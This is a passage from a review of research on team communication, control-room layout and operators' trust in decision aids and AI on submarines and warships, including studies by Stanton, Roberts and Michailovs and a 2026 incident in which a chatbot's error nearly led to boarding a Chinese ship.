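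Each operator has their own situation awareness and workload, so researchers question operators individually and compare the roles. A team's average workload could look comfortable while its operations officer is overwhelmed. Communication is harder to score because more of it can mean that people are sharing useful information or that they keep having to ask for it.

### Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork

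Both groups analyse communication with the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) method. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes how EAST was used earlier for an "information audit" of a submarine's sound room and control room, meant to guide the design of future tactical systems.

The audit followed a submarine's return to periscope depth. The crew reassesses the decision to return throughout the ascent, and the submarine goes back down if an unexpected contact appears.

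EAST uses recordings of the team to build three networks:

| Network | What it connects | How researchers build it |
|---|---|---|
| Social | People who speak to each other | Count the messages in the transcripts |
| Information | Ideas such as "bearing", "speed" and "solution" | Use software to find the main concepts in the transcripts |
| Task | Jobs that depend on one another | Watch and listen to the recordings, then ask experts to check the result |

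One measure of a person's place in the social network is centrality, which depends on how many links a message must cross to reach them:

centrality = sum of all distances in the network / sum of distances to and from that person

In a hypothetical five-person team, two sonar operators speak only to the sonar controller. The controller also speaks to the operations officer, who speaks to a motion analyst. The controller is one link from each sonar operator, one from the operations officer and two from the analyst, for a total of 5 links, or 10 counting both directions. The distances for all five people add up to 36, so the controller's centrality is 36 / 10 = 3.6.

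Now suppose both sonar operators can also speak directly to the analyst. The total distance falls to 28, and the centralities change as follows:

| Person | Messages go through the controller | Direct speech allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar controller | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| Operations officer | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| Each sonar operator | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| Motion analyst | 2.00 | 2.80 |

The controller still speaks to the same people, but the others depend on the controller less.

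Researchers use sociometric status to measure how often people speak, which centrality does not capture. A person's status is the number of messages they send and receive, divided by the number of other people in the team. An operations officer who sends 158.2 messages and receives 161.7 in a nine-person team has a status of 319.9 / 8, or about 40.

### The bottleneck at Southampton

These averages for the operations officer come from *Up periscope* (Stanton, Roberts and Fay, 2017). Ten teams, including one of serving submariners, returned to periscope depth in an easier mission with four contacts and a harder one with 13. Each mission took about 45 minutes.

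| Role | Messages sent, easier | Messages sent, harder | Status, easier | Status, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations officer | 158 | 204 | 40 | 51 |
| Sonar controller | 141 | 193 | 36 | 48 |
| Officer of the watch | 111 | 117 | 24 | 26 |
| First motion analyst | 37 | 62 | 11 | 17 |
| Ship control operator | 23 | 19 | 6 | 5 |

A person's role affected how many messages they sent much more than the mission's difficulty did (effect sizes of 0.80 and 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1). The officer of the watch was among the most central people in the team but sent far fewer messages than the two below, the sonar controller and the operations officer. Nearly everything that passed between the sonar operators and the motion analysts went through those two, which is why Stanton and colleagues call that link a potential bottleneck.

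Other results suggest that the two busy officers also held up the work. In the harder mission, teams created more than twice as many sonar solutions (10.7 compared with 4.6) but refined only slightly more (5.1 compared with 4.2). They also made fewer periscope sweeps and spent less effort identifying duplicate sonar contacts, jobs that the two officers helped to run. *Investigating Temporal Implications of Information Transition*, which timed the hand-overs in four teams, found that the longest delays were between one person and another. Some information was lost at every stage, and the extra talk in harder missions made hand-overs less efficient.

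### Seating people together

British submarines have a separate sound room because sonar operators once worked by ear alone and needed quiet. Screens and noise-cancelling headsets have removed much of that need. The Southampton researchers therefore put everyone in one room and sat each sonar operator beside a motion analyst. Once the senior staff had approved a contact, the pair could discuss it directly.

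*The effects of team co-location and reduced crewing on team communication characteristics* (Roberts, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ten teams that tracked another vessel while submerged. *Block off* (Stanton and Roberts, 2020) did the same with ten teams returning to periscope depth. In both studies, the new seating relieved the bottleneck. Teams talked more overall, but spread the talking more evenly and completed more tasks.

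Both studies also tested smaller crews. The University of Southampton's *Future submarine simulator increases efficiency through new command circle* (2020) predicts that automation will reduce staffing on future submarines, so it matters which tasks a team drops when it loses people. In the tracking missions, the smaller teams still completed more tasks than full teams in the old layout, but they dropped some tasks when returning to periscope depth under high demand.

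A case study of one Royal Navy team gives a closer view. Stanton and Roberts, in *Better Together?*, compared the old layout with the new one, then removed a sonar operator and a motion analyst from the new one. These are the results for the harder return to periscope depth:

| | Old layout, nine people | Together, nine people | Together, seven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between people | 704 | 1,112 | 872 |
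| Sonar contacts detected | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Speed estimates | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Solutions created | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Solutions refined | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Changes to a safe course | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| All tasks | 50 | 77 | 44 |

The smaller crew's total output fell from 50 to 44, a loss Stanton and Roberts describe as quite small. But that total includes course changes, which rose from two to ten. Without them, output fell from 48 to 34. The smaller crew detected fewer contacts, and Stanton and Roberts suggest that senior staff steered away from contacts so that the team could concentrate on fewer of them. That may be a sensible way to cope, but it is risky if the undetected contacts are the dangerous ones.

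The benefit of sitting together also varied by mission. In the easier return to periscope depth, the full team completed 37 tasks in both layouts. In the easier tracking mission, its total fell from 82 to 71. For the harder inshore mission, the paper reports a rise from 70 to 94, but the tasks it lists for the old layout add up to 88, so the gain was six. The team had used the simulator before and had a new commander, either of which could have changed its performance.

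### Facing inwards

In a circular layout, the officer of the watch sits in the middle and everyone faces inwards, so the officer can see people's faces as well as their work. Stanton, Roberts and colleagues (2020) tested this layout with ten teams in *Returning to periscope depth in a circular control room configuration*. People spoke to each other less, shared more information and completed more tasks than in the old layout.

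*The quest for the ring* (2021) tested the circle with nine serving submariners. They also completed more tasks, especially in harder missions, but they spoke to each other more, which is a drawback in a vessel that has to stay quiet. The researchers think this may be because the navy had no standard procedures for the new layout, so people had to ask for information they would normally have expected to receive. The sonar operators and motion analysts spoke directly in only three of the six missions, although they may have used gestures or listened to each other. The circle also came with large shared screens, so its shape may not have caused all the changes.

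The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* concludes that seating operators together and arranging them in a circle significantly improved team performance. That is true if performance means completing tasks. The reports on both ten-team studies of shared seating recommend objective measures of performance, which would show whether completing more tasks also made the tactical picture more accurate.

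### Sharing information between consoles

The CRUSE experiments measured how accurate each team's tactical picture was. In *The Impact of Information Integration in a Simulation of Future Submarine Command* (2021), sixteen teams of six novices used consoles that shared either a little information or a lot. With more sharing, teams built a more accurate picture, and their members had better situation awareness and lower workload.

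In the follow-up, which had redesigned consoles and a busier task, Michailovs and colleagues again found an effect on situation awareness but did not reproduce all the effects on team performance. The benefit to the team may therefore depend on what the consoles share and how they display it.

Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of information integration on team communication*, used EAST to examine how the teams worked. Sharing more information changed which members were most central, what they talked about and how the workload was distributed, but the overall structure of the networks stayed the same. Members who were more central reported higher workload. A display that reduces one operator's workload may therefore increase another's.

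People also need to be able to use the information they receive. In an experiment with eighteen teams of five, Michailovs and colleagues compared three kinds of console: ordinary ones, ones that shared the periscope's pictures, and ones that also shared the tools for analysing those pictures.

| Compared with ordinary consoles | Pictures shared | Pictures and tools shared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tactical picture | No improvement | Better |
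| Workload that people reported | Higher | Higher |
| Heart and skin responses to the task | Lower | Lower |

Pictures alone gave people more to look at but did not improve the team's result. When teams also had the tools, several people could analyse contacts at once and take over work from a busy colleague. The picture became more accurate, but this did not improve situation awareness or help teams complete their missions, which involved meeting another vessel and detecting close contacts.

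People reported more workload but their bodies reacted less, so either measure used alone would have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion about the design from the other. People who could see the pictures may have spoken less, which could explain the weaker bodily reactions because speech raises heart rate and skin conductance.

### Adding AI agents

The UK's Intelligent Ship project did put AI agents into a team, though on a simulated surface warship. The Ministry of Defence funded the project, and its research laboratory, Dstl, ran it. *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes four evaluations in which serving Royal Navy advisers worked with software for jobs such as planning routes, assessing threats and controlling damage. Each adviser used one to three applications.

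The researchers compared two arrangements. In one, each application advised its own user, and people carried information between applications. In the other, the applications exchanged information directly and presented their joint work to the crew. Afterwards, the advisers rated their workload, situation awareness and trust.

| When the applications worked together | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|
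| People felt less rushed, and perhaps under less mental demand | Mainly air defence and damage control |
| People reported lower situation awareness | Planning, transit and dealing with probes by other forces |
| People trusted the system less | Reported for the system as a whole |

Tate and colleagues call these effects only "potentially" significant and give no figures for them. The advisers used the connected version first, so some of the differences could come from practice. Unfamiliarity might explain the lower trust and awareness in that version, but it would normally make people feel more rushed, so the reduction in time pressure is harder to attribute to the order.

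Awareness may have been lower because people learned less about a plan when the software worked it out for them, a possibility the researchers also raise. The lower trust is harder to judge because the software was new and the comparison did not show whether its advice deserved more trust or less. People may also have found it harder to tell which application was responsible for a mistake, because the network selected which one answered each request. An adviser who had learned to doubt the route planner would need to know when a recommendation depended on it.

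Work on AI agents in submarine teams is at an earlier stage. UKRI's *Human-Centred Design of AI Agents in Underwater Maritime Vessels* describes a doctoral project at the University of Nottingham, running from September 2024 to September 2028, and reports no findings yet. The project will examine how to design an agent that fits into a control-room team, how the agent could use sensors to assess people's state, and how human its voice and appearance should be. It aims for people and computers to work together "in the most productive and trusting way", but an agent that people trust more is safer only if it deserves that trust. The periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues suggests that a voice that reveals mistakes may help more than a humanlike face.

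The Australian group also planned to study automation in teams. Michailovs and colleagues listed automatic tracking and cueing for the periscope among their research directions for 2020 to 2022.

### Could a team correct misplaced trust?

This evidence supports only hypotheses about how a team changes the effects of one operator's trust. A colleague might notice that the operator has accepted bad advice, or might equally treat the aid's mistake as fact because a person has already approved it.

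In the earlier example, Operator A accepted 12 of an aid's 20 wrong labels. If the sonar controller examines all 12 and recognises half of them as wrong, six reach the tactical picture. If the controller assumes that A has already checked them and examines only four, about two are caught and ten reach it. The controller may do even worse when relying on the same display as A, because the evidence that misled A could also mislead the controller. Distrust could also spread if a controller who remembers one bad label tells the team to ignore the aid.

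Hand-overs could make an aid's mistakes look more certain than they are. If an aid labels a trawler "merchant ship" with 60% confidence, the sonar operator might report "probably a merchant ship", the controller might pass on "merchant ship", and the motion analyst might receive only a speed based on that label. The Southampton study found that information is lost at every stage, which makes this plausible, but it did not test whether doubts about an aid are lost too.

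The changes that relieve the bottleneck could therefore help or harm the team. A motion analyst who sits beside the sonar operator can ask where a speed estimate came from, and the answer passes through fewer people. But the sonar controller and the operations officer also check the work that passes through them, and a direct conversation can bypass that check. Shared displays also let more people compare a label with the evidence, but Michailovs and colleagues point out that when people have to report information aloud, the rest of the room can hear conflicts between reports. If a wrong label appears on every screen, nobody may have a reason to mention it.

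## How far do the findings carry to real submarines and newer AI?

Most of the evidence on trust comes from students who worked alone for a few hours, in no danger, with a scripted aid that often made mistakes. A submarine crew differs on all these points. Some of the differences could make misuse more common at sea than in the laboratory, and others less common.

### Students and trained crews

A trained sonar operator may hear that a contact the software has labelled a merchant ship sounds like a trawler, while a student probably would not. This skill should reduce both misuse and disuse, because it helps the operator tell right labels from wrong ones. But experience also brings confidence, and an operator who trusts their own ear over the software will reject more advice, both right and wrong. Student experiments may therefore overstate how much wrong advice a crew would accept and understate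 how much right advice it would reject.

None of the submarine experiments has compared students and submariners using the same decision aid. The F-16 experiment compared pilots with novices. The pilots reported more trust in technology, which doesn't fit the idea that experts are warier, but the pilots were also much older.

Studies of professionals in other workplaces disagree with each other. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and found no support for it. Their crews ran procedures on a plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of software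 support. More support did not make the crews worse at handling a valve that failed to close.

Wickens and colleagues object that only the valve failed in the experiment, while the software kept working. A crew with a working assistant might well cope better with a broken valve, but that reveals little about what the crew would do if the assistant suggested a wrong step. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. Its test of situation awareness measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were, so an operator could score well without knowing whether the valve was open. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

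The objection about the valve is the most serious for a submarine, because a crew that handles a surprise warship well with a working classifier could still miss the classifier's mistakes.

### Long patrols and rare mistakes

More time with an aid should improve calibration, but only if operators find out when it was wrong. In the vehicle task, participants learned this after every mission. A sonar operator may never learn what a contact really was, and so could learn less about the aid in weeks at sea than in two hours in a laboratory. Suppose an aid mislabels one contact in ten, and the crew later confirms the identity of one contact in ten. After 200 labels, the aid would have made about 20 mistakes, but the operator would know of only about two.

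A long patrol gives operators more chance to notice patterns, such as an aid that fails near the coast. In most of the experiments, participants could learn how often the aid failed but had little chance to learn when it was likely to fail.

Manual skill is more likely to suffer. Babick, a retired naval officer, warns in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (an XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second in command) that sailors may lose the ability to work without AI, as they lost skill in navigating by the stars after GPS arrived. People can't lose a skill this way during a four-hour experiment, so laboratory results probably understate how badly a crew would do after months of relying on automation.

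Babick also notes that destroyer crews often alternate six hours on watch with six hours off for weeks. The experiment that kept active-duty sonar operators awake for 24 hours compared rested people with exhausted ones, but nobody has compared people at the start of a patrol with people weeks into one.

Rare mistakes should be harder to catch than frequent ones, because operators have less reason to check. The comparison between the 65% and 90% reliable Recommenders gave only weak support for this. Even the 90% reliable one was wrong far more often than an aid that makes one mistake in 1,000.

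### Danger and the chain of command

Balfe and colleagues point out that people's use of automation depends on the consequences of its mistakes. An operator who is already overloaded is more likely to stop using it if a mistake creates further problems. In the vehicle task, a mistake costs a little money and the next mission starts fresh. At sea, a wrong label can distort the tactical picture for the rest of the watch, so a single bad experience might cause much more disuse than it does in the laboratory.

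Fear could have the opposite effect if it makes people want someone or something else to decide. The available comparisons can't settle this, because researchers can't ethically expose one group to mortal danger. Instead, they have varied the size of a small cash penalty and staged the same evacuation in real and virtual buildings.

A participant who works alone also makes the final decision. On a submarine, a superior might catch a wrong label the operator accepted, or might order the operator to use one the operator doubts. Greeneville's crew trusted their captain and did not speak up, and a junior operator might be equally reluctant to challenge an aid the captain relies on. None of the experiments gave the same unreliable aid to both lone operators and full control-room teams, so the net effect of a chain of command is unknown.

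### What an artificial task can establish

Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build knowledge through realistic simulator studies of complex work rather than mainly through "models of questionable predictive value". The case for simpler tasks is that some failures are too rare and too dangerous for researchers to study properly at sea.

Suppose researchers want to know whether operators notice an aid's first mistake more often with one display than with another. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, they need about 97 operators per display, or 194 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the aid mislabels one contact in 1,000 and each operator receives 20 labels a day, an operator would wait an average of 50 days for the first mistake, and the comparison would take about 9,700 operator-days. The researchers would also need to know the true identity of every contact. In a laboratory,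 they can put the mistake at the end of a two-hour session without endangering anyone.

A controlled task can also isolate a cause. If a crew at sea makes fewer mistakes after getting a new display, the reason could be the display, a new captain or quieter waters. In a laboratory, researchers can change only the display.

How much realism a claim needs depends on how far it reaches:

- **Claims about what can happen** need only a well-controlled task. Students are enough to show that detailed reasons can increase agreement without helping people reject wrong advice, or that trust ratings and reliance can differ. Such results refute any general rule that explanations make people more careful.
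- **Claims about which design is better** need at least a check with experienced operators. A warning that a classifier fails near the coast might help a student but only slow down an operator who already knows it.
- **Claims about how often crews will make a mistake** need trained submariners, their normal procedures and realistic error rates. The finding that students accepted 27% of wrong advice in one version of the vehicle task is not an estimate for a submarine.

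### When the aid is a learned system

The Recommender follows a script, whereas a modern classifier learns from examples and a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates text in reply to a request. Navies have started to try such systems. *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026) describes three US Navy pilot programmes, including an assistant for radar maintenance that looks up documents before it answers.

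A learned system's reliability depends on where the crew uses it. The earlier classifier is right 95% of the time in the open ocean and 60% of the time near a busy coast. On a voyage with 90% of its contacts in the open ocean, it is right 91.5% of the time. On an inshore patrol with only 20% of its contacts in the open ocean, it is right 67% of the time. An operator who formed their trust on the voyage would start the patrol trusting the classifier far too much, even though the software had not changed.

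Software updates can also make what an operator has learned out of date. Suppose an aid labels 100 faint contacts and 100 loud ones. The operator has learned to check every faint contact and catches every mistake there, but accepts the labels on loud ones.

| | Mistakes on faint contacts | Mistakes on loud contacts | Total | Mistakes the operator misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 18 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
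| After the update | 4 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The update makes the aid more accurate but leaves five times as many wrong labels in the tactical picture. The operator's habit was well calibrated to the old version. The scripted experiments could not detect this problem because their aids did not change in this way partway through.

A language model can also argue fluently for a wrong answer. In the vehicle task, the detailed display revealed a missing storm because its symbols did not match the map. A chatbot that overlooked the storm could give several good reasons for choosing vehicle 1, none of which would show that it had left the storm out.

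Signal detection theory suggests that such fluency would do harm when the aid is often wrong. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. A persuasive explanation then makes all advice more believable by the same amount, raising those rates to 91% and 49% without changing the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′). With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the operator's correct decisions rise from 78 to 83 in 100. If the aid is right only half the time, they fall from 75 to 71. Fluent explanations could therefore look helpful in tests under easy conditions and cause harm in difficult ones.

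Research published in early 2026 gives some reason to worry about newer AI. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

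Both studies are about chatbot users in general, so they don't show how a sonar operator would behave with a language model in a control room. Experience may offer some protection, but Defense One (2026) reports a concern that AI could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions.

Language models also make reliance harder to score. *From Reliability to Fit* argues that asking whether AI is reliable enough to trust works reasonably well when it classifies objects or summarises information, but less well when it generates plans. If an AI classifies a contact as a trawler, researchers can score an officer's decision to accept that answer by checking whether the contact is a trawler. If it proposes a route that stays well clear of a warship but arrives an hour late, whether the officer should accept it depends on how much the hour matters. Researchers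 cannot count misuse and disuse of such plans until someone decides what a good plan would have been.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A chatbot's wrong answer has already come close to causing a confrontation at sea. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes the incident. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

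Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write up this conclusion in the military's usual format for such reports. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

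Officials checked the evidence only after an operation based on the report had begun. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the analyst did not detect the error and that commanders treated the report as accurate. The published accounts don't show whether the analyst compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, or what commanders checked before they sent the aircraft.

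In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to put too much faith in automated information. But Keating notes that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot, or doubted it but been short of time. The commanders may not have known that AI was involved, in which case we can't infer anything from their decision about their trust in AI.

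The report's format may have mattered more than anyone's attitude to the software. Schuler writes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Hand-overs in a control room could similarly hide where a label came from.

One incident can't show how often such failures happen. CNN's sources said comparable errors had occurred before, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many AI-assisted reports were right. The sources also said the US military has no single standard for verifying information from AI.

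### What officers and designers ask for

People who design and run warships want many of the features that researchers have tested. In *You can't just add autonomy*, Gladman, a naval architect, asks for future submarine systems that make their intentions clear, behave consistently, state their confidence and limits, and give the crew an unambiguous way to override them. He argues that submariners need clarity rather than more data, and that designers should consider the operator from the start.

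Babick's list for destroyers overlaps with Gladman's. He also wants AI that works without a network connection, shows the data behind its conclusions and fails "loudly enough that watch standers notice". Babick works for the company EdgeRunner and has installed AI on local hardware, so he has a professional interest in the demand for offline systems. CIMSEC's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* calls for transparency, reliability and thorough training in naval headquarters.

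| Request | Who makes it | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show reasons or source data | Babick, CIMSEC | Detailed reasons reduced disuse but not misuse |
| State confidence | Babick, Gladman | Labels and percentages did not help people tell right advice from wrong |
| Make failures obvious | Babick | A questioning voice helped greatly, but it flagged every mistake, which no real system can do |
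| Keep practising by hand | Babick | People who kept judging conflicts themselves recovered faster, but nobody tested regular drills |
| Provide a clear override | Gladman | Experiments measured how people took over, but did not compare override controls |
| Train people to question AI | Babick, CIMSEC | People warned that an aid failed in haze and fog made only partial use of the warning |

The experiments provide stronger evidence for showing the system's reasons than for showing a confidence score, though nearly all of that evidence comes from students. Engineering tests, rather than experiments on trust, can establish whether a system works offline. Consistent behaviour is harder to test, because a learned system may treat two contacts differently for reasons that neither the operator nor the designer can see.

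Designers also have to decide which jobs to leave with people. Frizell et al. (2024) expect warships to use much more automation over the next 20 years but still to need people for some decisions. They also identify relationships between people and autonomous systems that designers should avoid. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that automation could adjust to the operator, for example by taking on more work when the operator is overloaded. In their experiment, operators' ratings of their workload and fatigue helped predict who would miss a failure, but the researchers did not test a system that responds to those ratings. They also doubt that operators could keep giving them during real work.

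War on the Rocks (2025) goes further and argues that operators' own trust should be the decisive standard for military AI. Operators know things that a test report may miss, such as whether a tool is usable in the middle of a watch, and a tool they refuse to use is worthless. But their trust can change even if the tool performs the same. By that standard, the sonar aid in the 24-hour experiment would have been judged worse at the end of the night than at the beginning, although its error rates stayed the same throughout.
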